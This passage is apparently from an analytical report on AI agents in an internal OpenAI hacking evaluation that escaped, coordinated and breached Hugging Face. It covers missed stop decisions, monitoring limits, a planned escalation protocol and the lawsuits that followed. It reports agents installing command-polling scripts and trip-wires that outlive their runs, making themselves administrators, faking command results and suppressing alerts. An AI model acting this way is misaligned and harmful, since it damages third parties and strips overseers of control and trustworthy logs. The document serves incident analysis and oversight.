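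The second limit could have made a large difference on July 19. The alert came at 12:03, so staff would have had to pause the activity by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. Those secrets included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. But staff didn't link the alert to ExploitGym until later, and before then they wouldn't have known which runs to pause. They could have paused everything that used the package server, though that would have been much more disruptive.

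Stopping the agents would not necessarily have stopped everything they had started. One agent installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. Other agents set up automatic "trip-wires" to send information to the message board after their runs had ended. On July 19, agents from another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators.

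Human decisions may not explain why the attack slowed down. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but don't know which one.

### Doubts about the analysis

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. They delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

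The investigators reported errors by the analysis agents. One missed a large amount of data when it made an early chart. Another invented differences between two datasets. A third described an agent's attempt to alter Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no case of deliberate lying but aren't confident that they would have noticed it.

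This affects some findings more than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents comes mainly from a text search for the message board's address, so it is fairly reliable. The number that joined the attack and the accounts of their motives depend more on a model's interpretation. The dates of the staff's decisions depend on OpenAI's account, not on this analysis.

OpenAI could also redact the investigators' report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions. One reader of the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to these terms and wanted the kind of access American transport accident investigators get. Investigators with that access could ask the on-call staff why they let the June 27 run continue.

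### Whether today's monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI wasn't monitoring its models' reasoning during these evaluations, but it says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents openly described what they were doing in their reasoning. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token."

OpenAI's claim that a monitor would have sent a page "more than a day" before agents took the first secrets from Hugging Face's server is weaker than it sounds. The agents had been back on the internet for more than three days by then, so the page could still have come two days after they got out. OpenAI also used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this behavior in old records. If it tested the claim with one of those monitors, the result is weak evidence of how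 the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of breach. The company doesn't report how many false pages the same monitor would have sent.

Agents may also interfere with what a monitor sees. OpenAI found no attempt that altered the logs its monitors read, but Wijk and colleagues found faked command results in about 7 percent of their records. The faked results were small, obvious experiments, but they show that the agents could interfere in this way. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

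An alert also leaves the decision to stop a run to the people who receive it. Staff received an alert on June 27, investigated it competently and let the run continue. Better monitoring would have helped in July only if the people it alerted had stopped the agents.

### OpenAI's planned escalation protocol

In its August report, OpenAI says it is developing a protocol that would replace some of this live judgment with triggers graded by severity, each with a required response. The behaviors it lists include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing another company's security. For training runs, OpenAI plans separate thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during the run, and correcting it before the next run.

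The protocol is also supposed to set out who must respond and who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart. To stop activity, responders would use the company-wide tools that OpenAI is building. In the longer term, OpenAI wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

These plans address the right decisions. The activity on June 27 would have met at least one of the listed triggers, and someone would have been named as responsible for the restart on July 7. But OpenAI hasn't published the severity levels. It also hasn't published what evidence a restart would require, either under these plans or under its 30-minute rule. If coordination between agents ranks as a minor problem that requires only a notification, staff could follow the protocol and still repeat the June 27 decision. OpenAI was still developing much of this in August and may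 have settled these details since.

### Hindsight, needless stops and missing reports

The signals look clearer now than they did at the time. California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its summary from the same day says they "should" have.

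The first rule requires staff to stop when agents cross a boundary, and the responders had established that the agents had crossed one. Staff could apply the rule without predicting what would happen next, and hardly anyone could have predicted on June 27 that agents would break into Hugging Face two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly treats the June alert as a warning that the company failed to act on.

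Hindsight is more of a problem for the wording of the reconstructed rules, which fit the incident because their author knew what had happened. Someone writing a rule in April might have chosen "stop if an agent reaches the internet." That would have covered the breach in May but perhaps not the one on June 27, when responders found a message board and a route through the internal network.

People can also dispute what a written trigger means. In February, safety experts argued that one of OpenAI's models had triggered extra safeguards under the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Staff who wanted to keep ExploitGym running could have argued that agents in a hacking test hadn't breached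 anything.

A strict rule would also have stopped runs that were going to end harmlessly. California alleges that OpenAI officials reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If 80 such cases had occurred in one year and each had halted cybersecurity evaluations for two days, about as long as the July stop, the evaluations could have been down for 160 days. OpenAI uses these evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs, so the delays could affect safety as well as research.

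This is a good reason to limit a stop to one type of run and to make the restart check quick. It is a weaker reason for letting the June 27 run continue, because staff could have repeated the test. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often staff let similar runs continue without harm, so the downside of stopping all of them is uncertain.

The third objection is that a rule can't work if the people responsible for it never learn the relevant facts. This may explain what happened in May, if the team that saw the breach had no authority to act on it, and it partly explains July 7. It doesn't explain June 27, when the staff advising on the stop had the facts. A duty to report breaches to one named person would have helped in May and on July 7, if that person kept the reports and read them before approving a restart. It would not have helped from July 10 to 13, when no one at OpenAI had seen anything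 to report.

### Lawsuits and investigations

The courts may eventually provide some of the missing detail. A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in California in late September. The suit alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

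California's own suit, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state is asking for a court order to change the company's practices, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and a coalition of 15 states has demanded more transparency. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement of the coalition, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes the model as one OpenAI had released, but the main model was for internal research only.

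These are allegations and inquiries, not findings. California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. If the case goes far enough for the state to obtain internal records, it could learn who approved the July 7 restart and whether that person knew about the message board.
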